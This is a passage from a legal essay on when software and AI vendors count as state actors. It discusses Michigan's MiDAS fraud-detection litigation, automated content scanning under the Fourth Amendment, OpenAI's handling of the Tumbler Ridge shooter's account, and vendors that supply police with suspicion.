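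The reviewers' findings had legal force. If they sided with the insurer, the worker had to persuade a compensation judge to overturn them, and the insurer could withhold payment in the meantime. Many AI vendors supply only a recommendation, which an official then accepts.

A 2023 case in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, concerned a consulting firm's recommendation on a demolition contract. Inner City Contracting, a minority-owned business, had submitted the lowest bid to the township of Northville. The next-lowest bid, from a white-owned business, was almost $1 million higher. Fleis & Vandenbrink, the firm the township had hired to review the bids, recommended the higher one, and the township followed its advice. Inner City Contracting sued both the township and the firm, alleging racial discrimination and inaccuracies in the firm's reports.

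According to the State Bar of Michigan's summary of *Inner City Contracting, LLC v. Charter Twp. of Northville, MI* (2023), the court held that the consulting firm advising the township was not a state actor under the nexus test, which requires a close enough connection between the government and the disputed act for the act to count as the government's. The Section 1983 claims against the firm therefore failed. The claims against the township also failed, because Inner City Contracting had not properly alleged the grounds on which a local government is liable.

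Inner City Contracting could still pursue its claim against the consulting firm under Section 1981, a federal statute that bars racial discrimination in making contracts, including by private parties. That statute would not help someone like Dobbs, who complained of an unexplained error.

The ruling is a serious obstacle for vendors' critics because it shows that a firm can advise a government, have its advice followed and still be a private actor. Still, a vendor whose output automatically stops thousands of payments is in a different position from a consultant reviewing bids for one contract. Records of when officials override the software could help show that it makes the decisions rather than advising on them. To hold the company liable, a claimant would also need evidence that the company accepted that role, such as a contract to automate the decision.

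Other appeals courts have refused to apply *West* to every contractor. LSU Law Center's *Liability of State Contractors* cites a Third Circuit ruling that performing a public contract does not by itself make a contractor's acts the state's. It also cites a Sixth Circuit ruling that a private mental health facility under contract was not a state actor when it made personnel decisions. Those decisions concerned the facility's own employees, whereas disputes over a benefits vendor usually concern the work the government hired it to do.

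### What recent scholarship adds

Mukherjee and Chang discuss a Chicago case that shows how a vendor and a government can contribute to the same harm. ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by its sound, produced an alert, and an analyst at the company reviewed it. Police arrested a man named Williams because of the alert, and he spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. He sued the city. In 2023 a federal judge let the main claims proceed, finding it plausible that an arrest based on an unreliable alert violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures.

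Mukherjee and Chang attribute the harm to both the company, for supplying an unreliable system, and the city, for relying on it uncritically. They cite the city's inspector general, who found in 2021 that only 9.1% of police responses to the alerts produced documented evidence of a gun-related offence. The company disputes the inspector general's methods and findings.

Their analysis establishes who was at fault but does not apply the three state-action tests to the company. Another fact they report may be more useful for those tests. In a separate defamation case, a Delaware court noted a "pattern of alterations" to the company's findings, sometimes made at the request of police departments. If police had asked for a change to the alert that led to a particular arrest, the claimant would have a good argument for joint participation. Evidence of the general practice would not prove that police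 requested a change in Williams's case.

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, draw on early modern Protestant political thought to argue that people subject to power must authorise it, and that any system performing public functions must remain open to constitutional review. Their examples include allocating benefits, assessing criminal risk and regulating access to housing.

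Decisions about eligibility and suspicion could meet the existing tests, depending on who makes them. A private landlord's screening software would almost certainly fail, because private landlords have always chosen their tenants. To adopt the principle in full, courts would therefore have to drop the requirement that the function be one traditionally performed only by government, which the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Halleck*. Gillian Metzger, a law professor, would focus instead on how the government delegates its power.

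### Freedom, cost and the supply of software

The three tests also protect private freedom. If the non-profit in *Halleck* had been a state actor, it would have lost much of its discretion over what to broadcast. A software company might fear that one government contract would subject its whole business to constitutional limits.

That fear is exaggerated, because the tests apply to particular acts. Atkins could see private patients without owing them constitutional duties, and the Court held that his work for others did not change his status as a state actor when he treated prisoners. Similarly, SAS could owe constitutional duties to Houston's teachers without owing them to a bank that bought its software. A company can also decline government work, while a person whose benefits it helps to decide usually has no choice about its involvement.

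*Sullivan* raises a different concern, about who should regulate private business. A strict state-action requirement leaves that to elected legislatures. Lawmakers can specify how a vendor must test its software and explain its results, while a judge applying a general constitutional clause may settle those details only after years of litigation. This is a good reason to prefer a clear statute where one exists. The concern has less force where the legislature has done nothing and the vendor is carrying out the government's own duty, and in *West* the Court did not wait for a statute on prison contractors.

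Constitutional liability would also require vendors to pay for lawyers and insurance, and they would probably charge governments more. Small suppliers might leave the market, which would strengthen the largest companies. Crawford and Schultz's point about incentives weighs against these concerns, since some of the extra cost would pay for better testing. Agencies also bear the cost of failed software already.

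The facts of *West* complicate both arguments. North Carolina law provided legal representation and protection from liability to people who treated prisoners and were sued under Section 1983. A state could promise its software vendors the same protection. Vendors would then be less likely to leave, but taxpayers would again pay for the losses, and vendors would have less incentive to find errors. The proposal would therefore work best if governments could not promise to cover every loss, or covered only vendors that had met agreed standards for testing and repair.

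A claimant who proves state action must also prove a constitutional violation. Atkins argued that West had described only medical negligence, which does not violate the Eighth Amendment, and the Supreme Court left that question to the lower courts. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), the Court had already held that an official's mere carelessness does not deprive anyone of property or liberty under the Due Process Clause. The company that miscoded cerebral palsy could therefore be a state actor and still defeat a claim based only on the coding mistake. Dobbs would have a better constitutional claim if the company had known about the error and left it in place, or had agreed to provide the explanations and then did not.

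## How the state-action test worked against software firms in Michigan

In May 2015 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency found that Patti Jo Cahoo had committed fraud while claiming benefits two years earlier. She had not answered a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account ten months after her benefits ended, and the agency's computer system treated the missing answer as proof of fraud. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380.

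In 2017, Cahoo and four other people sued agency officials and three companies, SAS Institute, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. Over the next five years a federal trial judge, David Lawson, applied the state-action tests to the companies, first by reading their contracts and later by looking at evidence of how they had worked.

### How the system found fraud

The system was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, and its benefits side went live in October 2013. In December 2020, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules, and a case could pass through all of them without a person looking at it:

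1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
3. It found intentional fraud if no reply came in time. It also found fraud if the claimant chose certain answers, even if she indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
4. It issued notices that ended any current benefits and demanded repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
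5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded the money with interest and then intercepted her tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

Fraud, unlike a mistake, requires an intent to deceive, which MiDAS had no way of judging. The questionnaire didn't help, because it neither stated the facts behind the suspicion nor warned people that silence would count as fraud. An older version had done both. Two of the five plaintiffs said the agency had mailed their questionnaires to former addresses. Cahoo's went to the right account, but she admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

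Some discrepancies were also artificial. In March 2018, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described a formula called income spreading, which averaged a person's earnings over a quarter. Suppose someone earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other nine. The formula assigns her $400 for each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden income in the nine weeks she didn't work. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice listing earnings of exactly $733.45 for each of 13 weeks. The agency charged her $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824.

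The companies called automated adjudication a "myth" and argued that agency staff had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases. The computer records only partly supported them. MiDAS labeled the steps it took itself "batch." In Michelle Davison's file, employees' names appeared beside every step but one. In Kristen Mendyk's file, the "batch" label showed that MiDAS had moved her cases from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but an agency witness who reviewed the file still concluded that an examiner had decided them.

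Judge Lawson held that this difference did not affect the plaintiffs' right to sue. Employees applied the same logic trees as the software, and the trees required a finding of fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered. An employee's name in the file therefore did not show that anyone had weighed the facts.

### How many people it wrongly accused

According to BSP (2020), the law firm that defended SAS, the lawsuit claimed that the system had judged "tens of thousands" of people to be fraudsters. No court in the case determined the number.

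The best-known figure is that more than 93% of the 22,427 automated decisions the state reviewed involved no fraud, which would mean over 20,800 wrong findings. The complaint attributes this figure to Michigan's Auditor General. Judge Lawson repeated it in 2018 but did not confirm it, because he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The same caution applies to the claim that the agency's contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016.

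Two of the plaintiffs, Mendyk and Cole, each signed a settlement in bankruptcy court admitting fraud, although Mendyk maintained that she had reported the wrong amount by mistake. The admissions did not defeat their lawsuit, because the right to notice and a hearing also protects people who turn out to owe the money.

### The Labor Department's warning

The federal government helps fund state unemployment agencies and sets conditions on how they decide claims. In September 2015 an official at the US Department of Labor wrote to the director of Michigan's agency, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that a finding of fraud required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". The letter appears in the March 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

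Moffet-Massey had already switched off automated fraud findings in August, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. She still disputed the warning, replying that her staff had searched the federal manuals for "countless hours" and found no such limit. In November the department formally concluded that the practice had broken federal rules.

In a separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state later agreed to suspend collection and review the fraud findings from the automated period. Michigan's legislature also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. But *Zynda* dealt only with the agency's future conduct, and states are generally immune from claims for damages in federal court. Cahoo and the others wanted compensation for what had already happened, so they had reason to sue the companies and individual officials.

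### What the contracts seemed to show in 2018

The companies first asked Judge Lawson to dismiss the case before anyone had gathered evidence. In March 2018 he let three constitutional claims proceed, for denial of due process, unequal treatment and unreasonable seizure of property. He dismissed the Michigan tort claims because negligence and product liability did not cover purely financial losses, or distress without a physical injury. He also dismissed the warranty claims because the state, not the claimants, had bought the software. Constitutional claims were therefore the main way left for people who lost money because of a faulty government system to sue the companies.

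SAS and CSG argued that they were private actors, an argument FAST did not make at this stage. Judge Lawson accepted that a government contract alone would not make them state actors, but he relied on particular terms in their contracts. CSG, a consulting firm, ran the office that oversaw the project and was "responsible for utilizing and mentoring" state employees. SAS had to test its software, repair defects and work under the direction of state project managers. Judge Lawson concluded that both companies were plausibly "entwined" with the agency, a form of joint participation.

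A weak point in his reasoning was that he relied on an argument about public functions after saying the public function test did not apply. He wrote that the test "plays no role here" because the appeals court for Michigan limits it to activities such as running elections. A page later, his first reason for treating CSG as a state actor was that administering unemployment benefits is a power reserved exclusively to the state. He repeated both statements four years later.

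### Why SAS left the case

The evidence soon showed why relying on a contract was risky. SAS had supplied a system separate from MiDAS that searched the agency's data for suspicious patterns and alerted investigators. This system had its own contract, designs and tests, and the long list of tasks that had counted against SAS in 2018 concerned it rather than MiDAS.

In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the claim against SAS because the plaintiffs could not trace their injuries to the company, and they had also stopped pursuing the claim. The agency had decided all five plaintiffs' cases by the end of May 2015, and SAS's system did not go live until 11 June.

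The ruling left open whether SAS was a state actor. SAS's alerts were available to MiDAS for roughly two months before the agency turned off automated findings, so someone accused in July 2015 might have had a better claim. But Judge Lawson also found that SAS's software played no part in deciding cases or collecting money, and that finding would have been hard to overcome.

### What CSG and FAST contributed

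CSG and FAST were much closer to the decisions. They too argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning an injury that a court could trace to the companies, but Judge Lawson disagreed in December 2020. FAST had contracted to "design, configure and implement" its commercial software for the agency, and had configured almost every part of MiDAS. Lawson called CSG "a closer call", because someone who only gives advice is not responsible when another party chooses to follow it. He found that the plaintiffs had standing to sue CSG because it had also managed the project on site.

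Standing requires only a loose connection to the harm. To win damages, the plaintiffs also had to prove that the companies caused the harm and that it was foreseeable. Judge Lawson considered both questions in March 2021, when both sides asked him to decide the case without a trial.

CSG had recommended income spreading, complained that agency staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", and urged the agency to change that culture. It also helped write the tender, which specified a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention".

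CSG had advised the agency to state the facts of the accusation in its questionnaire and to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended, but the agency did neither. The review would have been weaker than it sounds, because an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation. Even so, CSG's proposal for review is hard to reconcile with Judge Lawson's later statement that CSG had recommended fully automatic decisions, unless he was referring to the tender.

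FAST had a stronger defence, because the agency wrote the logic trees and FAST coded them. The agency's project manager, Clayton Tierney, testified that FAST employees had helped to draft the wording of the forms, but two other agency managers said that no contractor had. However, FAST had promised in its contract that its templates would meet federal and state requirements for delivering notices.

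FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith and that no law prohibited automated decisions at the time. Judge Lawson pointed to a Michigan statute that required the agency to appoint "representatives" to examine claims, and held that software was not a representative. He left for trial the question of whether either company had caused the harm.

### The ruling that the companies were state actors

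In that March 2021 ruling, Judge Lawson overlooked the companies' argument that they were not state actors, and they asked him to reconsider. He ruled on their request in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2022), in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. This time he had the contracts, internal documents and sworn testimony, and he again held that both companies were entwined with the state.

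| | CSG | FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Managed the project and advised on fraud detection | Built and configured MiDAS, then maintained it |
| Links to the agency | Staff shared offices with state employees, used state email addresses and led mixed teams | Staff worked beside state employees, used state email addresses and sought managers' approval for their work |
| Main evidence against state action | The agency kept the power to set policy and decision rules | The agency controlled the logic trees, and witnesses disagreed about who worded the forms |

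Tierney, a state employee, described himself as the "dotted line supervisor" of both companies' staff. Judge Lawson concluded that this arrangement went well beyond an ordinary contract and that the plaintiffs did not need to prove a conspiracy.

The entwinement test helped the plaintiffs avoid a problem with the compulsion test, under which a vendor that follows the state's orders looks more like a state actor but less to blame. Judge Lawson could treat the agency's close supervision as a reason to call the companies state actors, and consider their share of the blame separately, as a question of causation. He had no sympathy for FAST's claim that it did what the agency told it to, and had written in 2020 that "just following orders" had not been a respected defence since the Second World War.

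Judge Lawson acknowledged that the state had to be connected to the specific conduct the plaintiffs complained about, and that a general working relationship was not enough. But some of his evidence, such as the shared offices and email addresses, is evidence only of a general relationship. Contractors installing a payroll system might have had those too. CSG's advice on income spreading and FAST's work on the notices are more relevant, because they bear on how people lost their money without a fair hearing. The parties disputed the evidence on the notices, and at this stage he had to read it in the plaintiffs' favour.

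CSG would also have a stronger defense now. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit held in the Northville demolition case that a consulting firm was not a state actor even though the township had followed its advice. CSG did more than that firm, since it managed the project and led state employees, but a claim based only on CSG's recommendations would probably fail.

### How the case shrank

The plaintiffs had hoped to represent everyone the system had wrongly accused. Judge Lawson refused to certify a class in December 2020, which left five individual claims. Three months later, he dismissed one of them. Another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, tried to join and revive the class action, but he ruled that she had waited too long.

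Losing the class also changed the legal question. The original complaint covered claimants whose benefits had stopped without warning, and in 2019 the Sixth Circuit allowed their due process claim to proceed against state officials. None of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits this way. The agency had accused them after their payments ended and taken their money months or years later.

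In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted qualified immunity to the last two state officials, Moffet-Massey and Stephen Geskey, who had led the agency's policy unit. The majority pointed out that each plaintiff had been sent notices and had several levels of appeal before losing any money. No earlier case clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

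That ruling did not end the claims against FAST and CSG, which were still pending in June 2023. Judge Lawson had already held that CSG could not claim qualified immunity. But the appeals court's account of when the plaintiffs lost their property would help the companies argue that no due process violation had occurred.

Neither the 2019 nor the 2023 appeal decided whether the companies were state actors. The conclusion that they were comes from one trial judge and depends heavily on how closely two contractors worked with one agency. Claimants can cite it as an example, but other courts do not have to follow it, and a vendor that delivers finished software from its own offices could easily argue that its case is different.

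### What the state paid

Other claimants sued the agency in state court in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution's due process guarantee. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

*Bauserman* strengthens the argument that suing the agency can be enough, since the claimants obtained compensation without having to prove that any company was a state actor. But they could do so only because the Michigan court allowed damages under the state constitution. Where state law offers no such remedy, a claimant who wants compensation may have to bring a case like Cahoo's.

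## Suspicion: when a company searches for the police or reports to them

The companies in Michigan worked under contract for a state agency. Google, Snapchat and OpenAI usually have no such contract when they scan what their users upload or type, but what they find can start a criminal case. The user's main constitutional protection is the Fourth Amendment, which usually requires police to get a warrant before they open someone's private files. It does not restrict a search by a private party, such as a landlord who opens a tenant's suitcase, unless that party is acting as a government agent.

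### When a private search counts as the government's

Courts decide whether a company was a government agent mostly by asking whether officials knew about the search and encouraged or accepted it, and whether the company searched to help the police or for its own reasons. A company that scans for child sexual abuse material because such images would drive away customers has its own reason, even if it expects to report what it finds.

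Companies have usually won on this point. In February 2026 Wisconsin's highest court held unanimously that Google was not a government agent when it flagged images in a man's Google Photos account, according to The Law Reporters' *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2026). In a case before the federal appeals court for New York, the defendant argued that the messaging app Kik had scanned his account on behalf of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the non-profit that runs the CyberTipline. The court agreed that NCMEC is a governmental entity but held that Kik's scanning was not a government search, Mondaq reports.

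Federal law lets a company decide whether to search. The D.C. Circuit (2026) explained that no law requires Google to scan for child abuse material, although Google must report any it finds.

### How far the police may look

The scope of a private search also limits what police may do next without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The Supreme Court held that a federal agent could look at the powder again, because he learned nothing beyond what the employees had already seen. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), employees opened misdelivered boxes of films and read the labels but did not watch the films. FBI agents watched them without a warrant, and the Court ruled against the government.

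Automated scanning is hard to fit between these two cases. It relies on a hash value, a short string of characters that software computes from a much longer one, in the definition that the Eastern District of Wisconsin's *United States of America v. Peter Braun* takes from another court. Identical files produce the same hash, so a company can recognise a known file without opening it. A typical case has four steps:

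1. Someone looks at an image, identifies it as child sexual abuse material and adds its hash to a list.
2. Another user uploads a file with a matching hash.
3. The company's software reports the match and sends the file to NCMEC, although no employee has opened it.
4. A police officer opens the file without a warrant.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC as part of the government, or at least as its agent, and held that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search because AOL had learned nothing about the email's text or the other three images. The court therefore did not have to decide the hardest question, which was how the case would have come out if the analyst had opened only the matching image.

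Six other federal appeals courts have since had to answer that question:

| Appeals court | Case | Could police open the matching file without a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | No |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | No |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | Yes |

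The first two courts to let police open a matched file without a warrant relied on the "near-perfect accuracy" of hash matching, a phrase quoted in *CA11*. They reasoned that if a match is that reliable, an officer who opens the file only confirms what the company already knew. In a case about a file in a Gmail account, the Eleventh Circuit (2026) also held that Google's automated match was a private search.

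The courts on the other side focus on whose file it was. In *Maher*, a Google employee had once looked at someone else's file with the same hash. The Second Circuit held that this could not extinguish Maher's rights in his own file, which nobody at Google had opened. In *Wilson*, the Ninth Circuit added that the officer learned something new by opening the images, namely what they showed. The Fourth Circuit compared a private Google Drive account to a filing cabinet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026).

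The courts that require a warrant have the better argument. Police who are almost certain that a locked case contains drugs still generally need a warrant to open it, so accuracy alone cannot justify searching without one. A hash identifies a file far more precisely than the labels in *Walter* identified the films, but the officer is still relying on a stranger's judgment, perhaps made years earlier, that the original image was illegal. Requiring a warrant is also a fairly small burden on the police because, as the Second Circuit noted, a match may well give them probable cause to obtain one.

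Some matches are also less exact than the word "hash" suggests. The D.C. Circuit noted that a file Google flags may not be identical to the known one, and that Google sometimes sends a report without human review. In January 2026 Wisconsin's highest court allowed police to view a file that Snapchat had flagged with a matching tool called PhotoDNA. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) calls the decision narrow. The defendant asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, but Wisconsin urged it not to, arguing that the case was a "poor vehicle" for settling the split (Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026)).

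Defendants have gained little even where courts found the search illegal. The usual remedy for an illegal search is to exclude the evidence from the trial, but courts often admit it if the police reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. Courts admitted the evidence for that reason in both *Maher* and *Lowers*, according to *What Google Finds, the Government Sees*, an opinion piece in The American Spectator. Police in those circuits will find it harder to rely on this exception now that the rule is clear.

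### When a classifier flags something new

Hash matching can find only copies of known files. To find new material, companies use classifiers, AI models that estimate how likely an image or message is to break a rule. The first of the four steps is then missing, because nobody has looked at the file or a copy of it. Courts that approved warrantless viewing because they considered hash matching nearly perfectly accurate would need a different reason to approve it for files flagged by a classifier.

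An invented example shows how much accuracy can fall. Suppose a classifier scans 10 million new images, of which 1,000 are illegal. If it catches 90% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones, it flags 900 illegal images and about 10,000 lawful ones. Only about 8% of its flags are then correct, which might not be enough even to justify a warrant.

The company can largely solve the problem by having an employee view the material before reporting it. In the Google Photos case, an employee did this, and the officer then viewed the same flagged files, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026). But if OpenAI sent the police a year of someone's chats when its reviewers had read only one conversation, the police would need a warrant to read the rest under the reasoning in *Ackerman*.

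The government may reply that users gave up their privacy by accepting the company's terms. The Second Circuit rejected that argument about Google's terms in *Maher*, though a court could treat a chatbot differently.

Human review is less reassuring when the company is looking for planned violence than when it is looking for illegal images. A reviewer who opens an illegal image can see what it is, but after reading a violent conversation they still have to guess whether the user means it and what the user might do next.

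### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI banned the account. At the time, it referred users to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, The Republic reported.

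On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

Later that month an OpenAI vice-president, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the first account. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would report the account if it were discovered today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

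O'Leary said the work on the new criteria dated from "several months" before her letter. OpenAI may therefore have had a looser test before the shooting but not applied it to accounts it had already banned. The minister later said the company would recheck old cases under the new standard, but a spokesperson did not confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

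The first lawsuits followed in April. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts theirs as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against OpenAI in the federal court in northern California. The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's leadership refused. No court has tested these allegations. The province wants OpenAI to pay for public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school.

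On 3 December the judge ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's chat logs. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. If the Act does not apply, chatbot users lose one of the few federal limits on what a company may voluntarily give the police.

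### Should a company have to report its users?

The province's central claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which a patient told his therapist he intended to kill a particular woman, and later killed her. California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it has no such duty. It also pointed out that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

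The comparison with a therapist is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and is professionally trained to judge danger, while OpenAI's reviewers see text from a stranger. *Tarasoff* also involved an identifiable victim, and OpenAI now reports some users who have named nobody. But like the therapist, the company may be the only one that knows of the threat. OpenAI's reviewers had studied this account eight months before the shooting, and the company now says the case deserved a report. Without a legal duty, it can also change its reporting criteria at any time.

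One reason to limit reporting is that very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so even careful reviewers will report many who would not have. Each report can lead to a police visit or worse, as it did for the Brazilian farmer, and the company does not have to hear the user's side first. A duty to report would make this worse if it penalized companies for failing to report but not for reporting mistakenly, because they would report whenever they were unsure. People in distress might also stop telling a chatbot what they are thinking. Some users already object to human review. A proposed class action accuses OpenAI of letting "strangers" at outside firms read millions of private chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

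Canada's government has proposed a middle course between requiring companies to report to the police and leaving the decision to them. Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in June, a new commission would issue guidelines on when chatbot and social media companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, a much lower bar than an imminent and credible risk. Companies would have to give the commission their criteria, the number of reports they made and the name of each police force they notified. This would be meaningfully more open than OpenAI's own figures, which do not name the agencies.

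British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, would make companies overcautious.

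A narrow duty to report would be easier to defend than a broad one. It could apply only after a trained reviewer has concluded that a user poses a credible risk of serious violence, and it could protect the company from liability for any reasonable conclusion, either way. Whether such a duty would have prevented the shooting depends on what the reviewers concluded and what the police would have done with a report in June 2025.

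### How a legal duty could turn the search into the government's

In the United States, a duty to search would create a constitutional problem that a duty to report mostly avoids. The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules allowed railway companies to test workers for drugs and alcohol after certain safety incidents but did not require these tests. The rules also overrode conflicting union agreements and gave the government a right to the results. The Supreme Court held that the government had encouraged the testing enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply.

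| What the law does | Likely status of the company's search |
|---|---|
| Leaves searching and reporting to the company | Private |
| Requires the company to report what it finds | Private, as courts have held for child abuse material |
| Removes obstacles to searching and claims the results | Possibly the government's, as in *Skinner* |
| Requires the company to search | Very probably the government's |

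A government search can be legal without a warrant. In *Skinner*, the Court upheld the tests because railway safety justified them. Reading everyone's private conversations to find evidence of crime would be harder to justify. If a court rejected the justification, it could bar prosecutors from using the evidence that the duty was supposed to produce.

Lawsuits can make it hard to separate a duty to report from a duty to search. A ruling that OpenAI should have warned the police about an account its staff had already reviewed would create a duty to report, while a ruling that it should have looked harder for the second account would come closer to a duty to search. One of British Columbia's claims, negligent undertaking, is that OpenAI publicly promised to detect and refer threats and then did both carelessly. If that claim succeeded, a company could reduce its legal risk by scanning less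 and promising nothing.

The Canadian bill avoids part of this problem by stating that companies do not have to search proactively for harmful content, although regulations could require technology that blocks uploads of child abuse material. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) still lists Canada's protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

### Vendors that supply suspicion to the police

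When police hire a company to find suspects, it is much easier to show that the company is working for the government. The harder question is often whether its work counts as a search. Drivers on a public road can normally expect others to see their number plates. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a week of someone's phone location records, because they reveal so much about a person's life. Networks of plate-reading cameras can also record where a driver goes, though less completely.

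Two drivers used that argument against Norfolk, Virginia, which had more than 170 cameras from the company Flock Safety. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city, finding that the network did not track people closely enough to violate the Fourth Amendment. A denser network could produce a different result. The drivers had sued the city, so the ruling did not decide whether Flock would be liable.

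Face recognition has led to several documented wrongful arrests. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns people who look similar. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a search matched a poor-quality image from a shop's camera to an old driving licence photo. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. The victim had also picked her out of a set of photos.

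That identification was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the software selects people who resemble the suspect, and a witness who sees one of them in a line-up may well make the same mistake. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a result followed only by a photo line-up.

Williams sued the city and a detective, not the company that supplied the software. Such a vendor could use the Northville ruling to argue that it had only offered a possible lead and that the police chose to make an arrest. That defence would be weaker if the vendor's staff had chosen the match or assured the police that it was reliable.

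Face recognition companies have faced more direct liability under privacy statutes. Clearview AI built its database by collecting billions of photos from the internet. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement giving the people who had sued it a 23% stake in the company. Their claims, largely under an Illinois law on biometric data, concerned the collection of their facial data, so the settlement does little for someone police arrest after a false match.

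Courts considering gunshot detection have mostly focused on how much police may do after an alert. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car leaving the area of a ShotSpotter alert, but only because officers also had emergency calls and other evidence. The judges compared the alert to an anonymous tip and doubted that it alone would have justified the stop. The Chicago lawsuit over a ShotSpotter alert was against the city, not the company.

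## Speech: why companies' content rules mostly escape the Constitution

When OpenAI closes an account or ChatGPT declines to answer a question, the user usually has no government official to challenge. To invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech, the user must show that the company is acting in the government's place.

### The company town

The best precedent for that argument is *Marsh v. Alabama*, a 1946 Supreme Court case. A shipbuilding company owned the town of Chickasaw, near Mobile, including its houses, streets, sewers and shops, and paid the deputy sheriff who policed it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature near the post office without the company's permission, and the state convicted her of trespassing. The Court overturned the conviction, reasoning that owners who open their property to the public for their own advantage lose some control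 over it, and that people in a company town need uncensored information as much as anyone else.

Taken broadly, that reasoning would cover any business open to the public. The Court extended it to a shopping centre in 1968 but abandoned that extension in the 1970s. *Marsh* now covers little beyond an owner that runs the equivalent of a town.

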